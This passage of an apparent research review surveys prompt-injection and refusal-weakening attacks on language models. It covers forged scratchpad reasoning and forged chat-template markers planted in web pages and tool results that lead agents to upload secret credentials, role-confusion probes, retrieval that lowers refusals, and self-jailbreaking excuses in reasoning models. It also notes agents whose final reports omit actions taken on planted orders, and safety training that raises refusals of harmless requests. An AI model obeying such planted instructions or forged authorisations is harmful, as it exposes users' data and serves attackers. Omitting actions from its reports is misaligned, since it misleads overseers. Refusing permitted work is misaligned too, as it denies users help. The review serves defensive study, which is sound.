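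Forged reasoning in a user message succeeded on over 80% of requests for GPT-OSS-120B. Struppek and colleagues reached 92.2% on the same model with a real forced prefix, an imitation safety check in its scratchpad. Moving the forgery from the model's reply to a user message may therefore have made the attack only slightly less effective. This is the best evidence so far for the strong form, which holds that the channel hardly matters. But the comparison is rough, because the two studies used different requests and judges, and Struppek and colleagues allowed five tries per request.

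### Forged reasoning in a web page

The same forgery works through a tool. Ye and colleagues gave an agent access to a command line and a folder containing a file of secret credentials. The user asked it to summarize a Wikipedia page and warned it not to execute malicious commands embedded in it. Each of 100 pages came in two versions. One contained a fake user command to upload the file to an outside server, and the other contained the same kind of command followed by a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified it. The researchers counted any attempt to send the file as a successful attack.

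The command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. With the forged reasoning, the rate was between 56% and 70% on all of them. In one published transcript, the agent's own reasoning first notes that uploading secrets is disallowed, then takes over the exception from the forged passage and sends the file. So the forgery didn't bypass the model's deliberation, which still took place and used the forged text as a premise. (Models can also write such premises for themselves, without an attacker.)

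A stolen file is harder to classify than a harmful answer. Training has suppressed an agent's tendency to take orders from a web page, but not uploading files, which an agent will do whenever its user has a good reason to ask. gpt-oss-20b sent the file after reading the planted command alone. The other models sent it only after reading the forged reasoning, which first had to remove their resistance to obeying the command.

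This experiment also lacks the controls that made the chat results convincing, because the tests of absurd reasons and rewritten style used only chat messages. The forged paragraph in the web pages added both a familiar style and a false statement about what the rules permit, and the agent may have treated the statement as true because it came from a tool.

### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues attribute all these results to role confusion, in which a model internally treats text as coming from the role the text imitates rather than the role it is labeled with. They measured this with role probes, which use the model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to each token.

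To train such a probe, Ye and colleagues started with 250 passages of ordinary web text that contained no instructions. They made five copies of each passage and placed one under each role: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the copies are word for word the same, the probe can tell them apart only by the label's effect on the model's internal activity. Ordinary conversations wouldn't work as training data because text under the user label also sounds like a user, and text in the scratchpad also sounds like reasoning, so the probe could learn to detect the style rather than the label.

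This design has two safeguards. The probe receives only the passage inside the label, not the label's own tokens. Random filler text evens out the positions, because an assistant's answer normally follows a scratchpad and so appears later in the context than other text.

If $h_t$ is the model's internal activity at token $t$, the probe assigns each role $r$ the probability

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h_t + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h_t + b_{r'})},$$

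where training sets the weights $w_r$ and $b_r$. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", and the probabilities of the user and tool roles "Userness" and "Toolness".

They first applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b. The model's scratchpad text averaged 85% CoTness under its correct label, 83% after they removed every label, and 85% when they put the entire conversation inside one user message. In that last case, the text's Userness was only 2%. Although the probe had learned only the effects of labels, it responded to style almost regardless of the label.

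The pattern held in four open models on 200 real conversations. Text that people had typed to a chatbot scored between 84% and nearly 100% Userness under its proper label. Under a tool label, where an injected command would appear, it still scored between 76% and 88%, and its Toolness never reached 20%. Relabeling had even less effect on text in the assistant's style.

For the system role, position mattered more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabeled text near the start of the context scored as system text, while a correctly labeled system message that began 100 tokens in scored about 5% on Systemness. This may help explain why user instructions sometimes override system messages. Ye and colleagues used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict which instruction the model would follow in 160 prompts where the two conflict. These predictions scored 0.74, compared with 0.59 for predictions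 based on the number of tokens, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### Does role confusion cause the attacks to succeed?

The probe scores fit the attack results closely. In the chat attacks on gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewriting the forged reasoning in ordinary prose lowered its score to 29%. In the web-page attacks, forged reasoning scored 84% CoTness even though it was labeled as tool output, and the planted command scored 51% Userness.

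Ye and colleagues also grouped 626 chat attacks by the CoTness of the forged text. Attacks in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time, and those in the highest-scoring group succeeded 90% of the time. But half of the 626 attacks used the original forgeries and half used the rewritten ones. Much of the increase therefore reflects the earlier finding that rewriting makes the attack fail.

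A test with planted commands is more informative. The researchers wrote 212 short frames to put around a single command. Some frames stated in plain words who the command came from, others imitated the message markers of various chat systems, and 30 had no connection to roles. The command itself never changed. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, theft succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. To check that this wasn't just the effect of claiming to be the user, they fitted the equation

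$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,d_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,d_{\text{tool}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of theft and $U$ is the Userness of the command, from 0 to 1. $d_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if the frame attributes the command to the user and 0 otherwise, and $d_{\text{tool}}$ is defined the same way for a tool. Among frames that name the same source, an increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of theft by $e^{0.601}$, or about 1.8. The probe therefore captures something that the frame's stated source doesn't.

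That still doesn't show that role confusion causes the thefts. A frame that raises Userness may also make the command look more urgent, or more like something to act on, and either could raise the success rate without role confusion. A stronger test would change the internal signal without changing the text, as Kwon did with the signal for harm. The result is hard to predict, since the internal signal that Liu and colleagues found in the same model had no special influence on its behavior.

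The scope is also narrow. Ye and colleagues probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the thefts involved only gpt-oss-20b, the one model in their study that often obeyed a planted command even when it came without forged reasoning. The probes show that style and label affect the same measurement and that style usually affects it more. A model might still record the true label elsewhere in its activity and fail to use it.

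### Forged turn markers

ChatInject, an attack by Chang and colleagues, forges the structure of the conversation rather than its style. It puts copies of the chat template's message markers inside a tool result, so that the planted instruction appears to be in a new message from the user. If the agent's software converts a copied marker into the same token as a genuine one, the model has very little basis for telling them apart.

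The tests covered six open-weight models on two benchmarks of agents under attack. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel booking and the workplace chat program Slack, and InjecAgent covers attacks that cause direct harm or steal data. When the order was in plain text, the attack succeeded on average 5.18% of the time on AgentDojo and 15.13% on InjecAgent. With forged markers, the averages rose to 32.05% and 45.90%.

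Individual models varied widely around the averages. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 rose from 0% to 57.3%, but Grok-2 only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's resistance to its template, which has no strong markers to copy.

Other results also suggest that the models respond to specific markers. Markers from another developer's template generally worked better the more closely they resembled the target's own. When Chang and colleagues replaced the letters in the markers with look-alike characters from other alphabets, success on three models fell back to roughly the plain-text rate. Those forged markers looked the same to a person, but the software turned them into different tokens. The resemblance to a chat was therefore not enough by itself, which sets ChatInject apart from forged reasoning. Software can in principle remove or neutralize a copied marker, but a writing style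 isn't a separate object that a filter can take out. (Even for markers, simple filters are unreliable, because slightly damaged copies still worked.)

In a more elaborate version, the tool result contained a forged seven-turn conversation in which the assistant gradually agreed to carry out the attacker's order. With markers, this attack succeeded 52.33% of the time on InjecAgent. The same conversation in plain text succeeded 7.7% of the time on average, so the assistant's forged agreement had little effect on that benchmark unless it looked like part of the real conversation. The plain version did better on AgentDojo, succeeding 20.0% of the time on average, compared with 39.0% for the version with markers.

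In nearly all of these cases, the agent is obeying a planted order. The forged markers make the order appear to have a higher rank, and the agent treats it as the instruction hierarchy requires for that rank. An attacker can achieve this without forging markers. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, presented planted orders as follow-up requests from the user and added directions to return to the original task. The agent's final report then often left out what it had done in response to the planted orders.

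### A forged thought sent through a tool

One version of ChatInject resembles a literal forced prefix. After the planted instruction, Chang and colleagues added a forged thought, a single word of agreement between the markers that open and close the model's scratchpad. The context then appears to contain a user's request and the beginning of the model's response. They tested this version on only three of the six models because the other three have no scratchpad markers in their templates.

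| Model and benchmark | Order in plain text | With forged turn markers | With markers and a forged thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, InjecAgent | 8.5% | 39.4% | 40.1% |
| GPT-OSS, InjecAgent | 0.0% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| GLM-4.5, InjecAgent | 0.0% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3, AgentDojo | 17.5% | 54.8% | 66.1% |
| GPT-OSS, AgentDojo | 0.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.5, AgentDojo | 0.3% | 20.3% | 24.8% |

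The thought changed the success rate by between −3 and +12 percentage points, averaging just under 5. The turn markers accounted for most of the effect by changing who seemed to be giving the order.

A prefix might have so little effect here for at least two reasons. First, the forged thought sits in a tool result, which ends before the model's turn begins, so the model can still refuse at its first token. Second, a single agreeable word is a weak prefix anywhere. Struppek and colleagues found that generic agreeable openings, even at the start of the reply itself, were far less effective than imitations of an internal policy. The paragraphs of forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues planted in web pages were much closer to such imitations and had a much larger effect. Sending the same paragraph through a tool result and through the open scratchpad would separate the effects of position and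 content, but neither study did this.

Chang and colleagues also tried a forged record of the agent deciding to use a tool for the attacker's task. In most cases this worked better than the forged thought. Compared with turn markers alone, it raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 20.3% to 36.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 29.3% to 44.2% for Kimi-K2, but lowered it by 4 points for GPT-OSS. As with real prefixes, an agent seems more likely to carry out the task after a specific commitment than after a bare agreement. But the forged record also repeats the attacker's order, which may explain some of the gain.

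### When models trust tools too much

Research at FAR.AI suggests that models don't judge sources by style alone, and that giving untrusted text a lower-ranked label can greatly increase its influence, the reverse of the instruction hierarchy. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, studied models that judge other models' work, for example by marking an answer to a math problem. They expected that delivering the untrusted answer as a tool result, the lowest-ranked kind of text, would protect the judge from manipulation.

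An automated attacker searched for a fixed text that would win a good verdict, with the same effort against each layout. The best texts were then tested on new questions. Across seven models and three judging tasks, 60 comparisons were made between layouts with and without the tool label. The label raised the attacker's success in 29 comparisons and lowered it in one, while the other 30 showed no clear difference.

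The effect was strongest for math. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 28% of the time when everything was in a single user message and 60% when the answer arrived as a tool result. An explicit warning not to trust the answer reduced the rate to 2% when the answer was in the user's message, but the rate was 63% when warnings were combined with the tool label. Many of the successful texts included a claim that the answer had already been checked and found correct.

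Gros and Gleave suggest that training teaches models to rely on tools for facts. A calculation or a search result is usually more accurate than what the model remembers, so a model may learn that tools have no authority to give instructions but are almost always correct. A false report of a completed check exploits this trust in the accuracy of tools. In the first section's terms, the judge that accepts the report has made an error based on false information rather than resumed a suppressed behavior.

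This offers a rival explanation for part of the web-page result. Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning which said that policy allowed the upload, and an agent that believes what tools report could act on that statement without mistaking it for its own thought. The absurd reasons are evidence against this explanation in chat messages, but nobody tested them in a web page. The high CoTness of the planted reasoning supports role confusion, and both processes could contribute.

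The two explanations predict different results for the missing control. If agents mistake the passage for their own thoughts, rewriting it in ordinary prose should stop most of the thefts, as it stopped most of the harmful answers. If they believe the passage because a tool reported it, a plain statement that policy allows the upload should cause about as many thefts as the original passage.

Most of the models that Gros and Gleave tested answered without extended reasoning. When they replayed the math attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning, the attacks succeeded 27% of the time under the tool label, compared with 97% without reasoning. The attacker hadn't optimized these texts against the reasoning version, so 27% probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

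### Newer models

The models that Ye and colleagues and Chang and colleagues attacked date from 2025 or earlier, and Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models show steady improvement against prompt injection. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 clearly more resistant than Sonnet 4.6. On an external benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result Anthropic had seen from any model. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark for indirect injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared.

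The rates themselves can be very low. According to the vendor Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 puts the success of adaptive injection attacks on coding agents at 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts in each scenario. A low rate protects an agent less if an attacker can keep trying. If 0.41% were the chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, 200 of them would succeed at least once with probability

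$$1 - (1 - 0.0041)^{200} \approx 0.56.$$

An agent that resists one version of an attack will tend to resist similar ones, so real attempts aren't independent and the true figure is probably lower.

Better scores also don't show whether newer models track where text comes from or recognize more kinds of attack. Role probes could help distinguish these explanations, but they require access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders have only for open-weight models.

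*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for these newer Claude models, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved but that Mythos 5.1 is relatively prone to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. The forged reasoning in the Wikipedia pages included such a claim, that the rules permitted the upload.

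## Ordinary web pages that make refusals rarer

A web page can make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests even when nobody has tampered with the page. Developers connect models to search because it makes their answers more accurate. Either the software finds documents related to the request and adds them to the context (retrieval-augmented generation), or the agent runs the searches itself. In the experiments on this effect, the pages contain no planted instructions, and only the user has bad intentions, openly asking for something harmful.

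### Agents with search refuse less

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with and without retrieval. Four were open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which were also tested as "uncensored" copies with weights edited to remove refusal. The table shows how often each version refused on SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Web agent with safety prompts | Uncensored, no retrieval |
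|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 65% | 61% | 82% | 58% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 63% | 57% | 78% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 47% | 67% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 63% | 68% | not tested |

Retrieval lowered every model's refusal rate by 7 to 39 percentage points. The Llama and Mistral web agents refused about as rarely as their uncensored copies, partly because the editing that produced those copies had worked poorly on these two models. Where the editing worked well, as with Qwen, the web agent still refused far more often than the uncensored copy.

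The safety prompts told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterward. They brought Llama back to its original rate and helped the other models less. They made no real difference for Qwen or Mistral on a second web agent built with different software.

Agents also refused fewer questions about social groups, but this drop is harder to interpret. One of the questions was whether men or women are more likely to be secretaries. An agent that looks up the figures and reports them refuses less often, but it isn't obviously less safe.

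Yu and colleagues offer two explanations. Retrieved text may lead the model to treat its task as summarizing sources instead of judging a request, or the agent's instructions to search and answer may outweigh its safety instructions. The main comparison can't separate these explanations because the agents had both new documents and new instructions. In another test, on Llama, a single document lowered the refusal rate, and retrieving many more lowered it only slightly further. Nearly tripling the accuracy of the search made little difference. They conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content.

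### Harmful answers from harmless documents

A simpler explanation would be that the search finds harmful information and the model passes it on. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this by putting 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Unsafe replies from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Yet only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer, according to two automated judges. Llama replied unsafely 31.5% of the time with those sets and 7.9% of the time with the harmless ones. Weighting each rate by how often it applied gives

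$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% = 9.2\%,$$

so about four-fifths of the unsafe replies followed harmless documents.

In some of these replies, the model put harmless material to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training taught models to refuse direct questions but not requests to summarize sources, and that a model draws on everything it knows once it has started to answer. The second suspicion fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply.

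The effect varied between models. With harmless documents, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.6% to 11.4%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### Four ways to deliver the same page

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) chose the pages in advance, which let them vary how a page reached the model separately from what it contained. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages. GPT-4 rated each page's relevance to the request from 1 to 5, and they kept only pages that scored at least 3. GPT-4 also rated each page's stance, from 1 for a page that opposes the requested behavior to 5 for one that supplies what the request asks for. Eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests under four conditions, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

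| Condition | What the model receives | Mean harm score |
|---|---|---|
| No page | The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| Pasted in | The page's text followed by the request, in one message | 2.47 |
| Fetched during the request | The request with a link, which the agent opens before answering | 2.66 |
| Fetched before the request | A harmless request to open the link, then the harmful request in a later message | 2.44 |

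Most of the increase came from the page itself. Pasting it in added 0.67 points, and making the agent fetch it during the request added another 0.19. The share of replies scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the agent fetched one.

The page's subject mattered more than how it was delivered. When Nawal and colleagues replaced the relevant pages with unrelated ones, the mean score for pages fetched during the request fell from 2.66 to 1.72, slightly below the score with no page. The unrelated pages were about malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a flaw in the Linux operating system. A page therefore had to concern the subject of the request to weaken refusals, and being about something dangerous was not enough.

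### Pages that warn against the request

Pages that supplied what the request asked for had the largest effect, with a mean score of 2.91. Pages that opposed the behavior, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, also raised the mean, from 1.80 with no page to 2.25. Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox and describe it as a 25% increase in harmful compliance, but the 25% is the increase in the mean score, not in the number of harmful replies. The increase is 0.45 points on a scale that starts at 1.

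The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. It averaged 0.70 points in the four Qwen models and 0.20 in the other four, which include Gemma-3-12B, where the score fell slightly.

In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat in the voice of the bomber, but wrote one after it read a fire-safety page on how to respond to such threats. The page contained no threat to copy, so the text came from the model's own knowledge. In a sample of such cases from two Qwen models, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the replies didn't appear in the page. Most replies also shared more words with the same model's answer when its refusal was disabled than with the page. This word overlap is weak evidence, since two answers to the same request will have many words in common anyway.

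Nawal and colleagues also measured the probability that a reply would open with a word typical of refusals.

| Context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83.4% | 92.1% |
| Page opposing the behavior | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| The same page with words about the harmful subject replaced | 65.4% | 81.0% |
| Unrelated page, fetched in the same way | 77.0% | 79.0% |

These figures correspond to the first factor in the arithmetic of a forced prefix. A prefix would remove that factor entirely, while the opposing page raises the chance of an opening other than a refusal from about 17% to 82% in the smaller model. In these two models, then, an ordinary tool result can have much of the effect that a prefix has at the first token.

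The size of the drop is probably not typical, because Nawal and colleagues say they measured it on 50 requests per model where an opposing page had raised the harm score. Elsewhere, though, they count only 26 and 28 such cases in the samples of 100 that the 50 came from. Their list of refusal words also includes "I" and "As", which can begin many replies that aren't refusals.

For the Qwen models, this is good evidence for the weak form of the forced-prefix idea. An unrelated page in the same position has much less effect, and a fire-safety page contains neither an order to write a threat nor a false claim that the agent is allowed to write one. But the model isn't continuing a behavior that the page began, so the effect must work differently from a prefix. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page activates what the model knows about the subject. It's also possible that the model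 misjudges the request as legitimate because the source is respectable. The result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that documents rarely led Gemini astray, because the main test questions in that study didn't ask for harmful content.

### Commitment bias

Fetching the page during the request produced a mean score 0.22 points higher than fetching it beforehand, and seven of the eight models scored higher. Nawal and colleagues attribute this to commitment bias: an agent is less likely to refuse a harmful request after it has acted on it by opening the link.

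They tested several other explanations on six of the models, using the pages that supplied what the request asked for. Fetching these pages beforehand lowered the score by 0.29. A harmless greeting before the usual combined request lowered it by only 0.10, so the extra turn explains about a third of the difference. One exchange of small talk between the fetch and the harmful request lowered the score by a further 0.11, but a second exchange lowered it hardly any more, so the page doesn't steadily lose influence with distance. In a separate test of nine models, a pasted page formatted to look like a tool result still scored lower than a fetched page in eight of them.

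Nawal and colleagues note that the gap shrinks from 0.41 in the smallest Qwen model to 0.21 in the largest, and suggest that small models are less able to override a "primed trajectory". This is as close as they get to comparing commitment bias to a forced prefix. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*. They find that searching before a model can refuse is more harmful than searching afterward, and relate this to earlier work on shallow alignment and non-refusing openings.

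Comparing the tool call to a prefix is an interpretation, but it has some basis. The call carries the assistant's label, follows the harmful request and comes before the answer, so if it makes compliance more likely, the agent has in effect supplied its own prefix. But the call ends before the page arrives, so the model can still refuse. Opening a page also commits the agent to much less than an agreeable first sentence does, because the agent might read the page to give a safe answer. Consistent with this, the gap between the two ways of fetching shrank from 0.22 to 0.12 points when the page was unrelated to the request.

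At least two other explanations remain. One is that the agents were simply obeying the developer. The system prompt told them to call the tool first and then use the result to answer the request. These instructions push an agent toward answering a harmful request if it fetches the page during that request, but if it fetched the page earlier, it has already carried them out when the harmful request arrives.

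The other is the order of the text. When the agent fetches a long page during the request, the page comes between the request and the answer. In the two lower-scoring conditions with a page, where the page was pasted in or fetched beforehand, the request comes after the page, and the scores are almost identical (2.47 and 2.44). A model may judge a request better when it has just read it. Results on harmless trivia questions also fit this explanation. Seven models answered 85.0% correctly when they fetched the page first and 68.5% when they fetched it during the question. To separate the effect of order from that of commitment, the software could open the link itself and place the page after the request, so that the agent takes no first step.

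*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents gave harmful replies up to twice as often as the underlying models, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. Harmful replies were more common when the agent searched, and more common still when its queries were unsafe. But when an agent decides whether to search, its decision may be a symptom of willingness to help rather than a cause, since a model already inclined to comply would also be more likely to look for the material. Nawal and colleagues largely avoid this problem by telling every agent to open the link.

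Zhan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for both safe queries and safe answers, which reduced harmful replies by over 90%. Tests without the query reward suggest that it contributed to the reduction.

### Content or mere presence

Yu and colleagues hold that refusals become rarer mostly because retrieved text is present at all, whereas Nawal and colleagues hold that the text has to be relevant. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) bears directly on this dispute. It tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, random harmless documents, documents on the right topic that lacked the answer, and a document that contained it. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

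All five models gave harmful replies most often when the documents contained the answer and least often when the documents were random. On-topic documents that lacked the answer left Gemma, Llama and Ministral at roughly their normal rate or below it, raised Phi's rate only slightly, and clearly raised Qwen2.5-7B's. One Qwen2.5-7B reply contained a statement that the documents lacked the information, followed by a method from the model's own knowledge.

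The result for random documents counts against the idea that any retrieved text weakens refusal, but it is harder to interpret because the prompts instructed the models to answer only from the documents. Many refusals were therefore just statements that the documents didn't contain the answer. The same instruction may hide an effect of on-topic documents, because a model that had become more willing to help would still have had nothing it was allowed to use.

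An experiment by Nawal and colleagues avoids this difficulty. Six models first opened an encyclopedia article about bicycles, then received the harmful request with no instruction to rely on the article. Their mean score was about 1.7, compared with about 1.8 for the same models with no page, so reading a page apparently doesn't weaken refusal in these models by itself. The agents tested by Yu and colleagues searched for material related to the user's request, so most of what they found was presumably relevant. Because Yu and colleagues never tested deliberately unrelated pages, their results don't show that relevance is unimportant.

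Relevance doesn't have the same effect on every model. The two newer studies agree on the three models they both tested. Nawal and colleagues found that opposing pages raised the mean score by 0.93 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B, and lowered it by 0.05 for Gemma-3-12B. Only the change for Qwen was statistically reliable, and Qwen was also the only one of the three that Indira Saravanan and Fraser found to be more harmful with on-topic documents. A page that supplies the answer is a risk for all the models they tested, but it may be largely particular models that share harmful knowledge of their own after reading a harmless page.

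### Larger and commercial models

Refusal rates generally fall less in larger models. In tests by Yu and colleagues on SafeArena, a Wikipedia search tool reduced refusals from 82% to 24% for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and from 91% to 70% for the 27-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's Operator, a commercial web-browsing agent, refused 79% of another set of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% for a model without tools.

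Nawal and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on larger models, most of them closed. Opposing pages raised the mean score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini models. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, on the grounds that pages about copyright enforcement don't match the work requested. For those requests, opposing pages lowered the scores of Claude, DeepSeek and both Gemini models by between 1.75 and 3.38 points. Including these requests in proportion to their number would cancel or reverse the average increase for all four models.

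Commitment bias also varied by model. Fetching the page during the request instead of beforehand raised the share of harmful replies from 4.3% to 11.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 8.5% to 17.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made little difference for three other models, and it lowered the share from 32.7% to 23.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

Those tests supplied a link, so they don't show how often an agent would look for a page on its own. When Nawal and colleagues suggested consulting the web but left the decision to the model, Qwen2.5-3B tried to open a page for 85.1% of harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7% and o4-mini for 1.4%. None of these studies covers a model released in 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

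## Scratchpad reasoning that talks a model out of refusing

Of everything in an agent's context, a reasoning model's scratchpad comes closest to a forced prefix, because it carries the model's own label and comes directly before the answer. If $x$ is the request, $r$ the scratchpad and $a$ the answer, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r),$$

where the sum runs over every scratchpad the model might write. The first factor is the chance that the model writes $r$, and the second is the chance that it gives the answer $a$ after $r$.

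In reinforcement learning, developers commonly reward only the final answer, so a scratchpad that solves a math problem earns a reward only if the answer uses the solution. This trains the model both to write useful reasoning and to rely on its reasoning, so it may also rely on reasoning that is bad.

### Self-jailbreaking

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined how training on harmless reasoning tasks affects a model's refusals. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The training data consisted of mathematics, science, puzzles and code. One series, s1.1, learned from only about 1,000 problems with worked reasoning.

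On StrongREJECT's harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. The reasoning models made from them did so 60–95% of the time, even though users made no jailbreak attempts. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested this, and then helped.

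Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and they sorted the justifications into six kinds. The model assumes that the user means well, that the question is hypothetical, that the answer will do some good, that the law allows an exception, that the purpose is educational, or that the purpose is fiction. The first three were among the most common in 100 scratchpads they classified by hand. The models did not copy these justifications from their training examples, since phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" don't occur in the s1.1 training data.

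The models could still recognize harm. In over 85% of the cases, the scratchpad also identified the request as harmful or illegal, and when asked directly, the models classified 95–99% of the requests as unsafe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* independently describes the same sequence, in which a model recognizes the harm and then overrides that judgment.

The increase from under 5% overstates the scratchpad's effect. The reasoning training changed the models' weights, which a forced prefix does not do, and only 20–60% of the harmful answers followed a recognizable excuse. The grading was also strict, counting a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contained one non-trivial detail.

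### What the excuses change inside the model

Yong and Bach measured two internal signals in s1.1-7B, one for willingness to comply and one for how harmful the request seems. In 102 scratchpads, they compared each excuse for complying with a replacement sentence that the model generated at the same point. The excuses raised the compliance signal by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm signal by 2.9, while the replacements barely changed either. Strengthening the harm signal right after an excuse brought back refusals.

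They infer that reasoning training makes a model more compliant, and that the excuses then make the request seem less harmful. The comparison of sentences supports the second inference, though it measures internal scores, not whether the model went on to refuse. The evidence for the first also suggests that the scratchpad doesn't account for all of the compliance. At the last token of the request, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B's compliance score was already strongly positive, while the original Qwen model's was strongly negative.

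### Training models to reason about safety rules

A small amount of safety data reversed most of the damage. Yong and Bach added 50 examples from *STAR-1* (2025) to the original training problems and trained s1.1-7B again from the Qwen model. *STAR-1* has 1,000 examples, in which the reasoning goes through a written policy for the relevant type of harm before the answer. Harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and scores in science and mathematics held steady. When attackers forced the opening of the reply, the rate fell from 92.1% to 14.6%.

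About 37% of the retrained model's safe replies still had an excuse in the scratchpad. The 50 examples seem to have mainly affected the second factor in the formula, since the model kept writing excuses but its answers stopped following from them.

STAR-1 applies deliberative alignment, which trains a model to identify the relevant safety policies and reason over them before it responds (*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, 2026). OpenAI used the same method for GPT-OSS-20B. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared that model with three others on difficult harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of them, and the others with between 47.3% and 86.9%. But GPT-OSS-20B also refused 44.9% of harmless requests, more than any of the others.

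Ri and colleagues then tested the models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B refused more requests of both kinds, while Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply with more of both. No model became consistently better at telling the two kinds apart. Four models are a small sample, but the results suggest that reasoning strengthens whichever tendency a model's training favored, refusing or complying.

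Their results also show that training on safety examples can have harmful side effects that science and mathematics tests would miss. Training on STAR-1 reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 41.0%, but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 45.5%. The same training raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance with harmful requests from 26.5% to 71.7%. Safety examples can evidently damage a model that already has safety reasoning, even if they help a model that has little.

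### How early the outcome is settled

Ri and colleagues found that whether a model will refuse is mostly settled before it starts reasoning, which suggests that its reasoning about safety is mostly not deliberation. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity at the first token of the scratchpad to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. A second probe given only the token itself did little better than chance. The signal predicting refusal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near its end.

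They also cut scratchpads short at various points and sampled eight final answers from each shortened version. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, $4q(1-q)$ is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 after a fifth of the scratchpad. If every scratchpad were alike, at most about 6% of the answers would have gone against the majority.

Some scratchpads read like deliberation. Between 15% and 34% of them, depending on the model, switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance. Ri and colleagues drew 100 answers from just before and just after each switch. Between 71% and 92% of the switches made no significant difference to the answers, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. The switches that did make a significant difference nearly always moved the answers in the direction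 the text implied.

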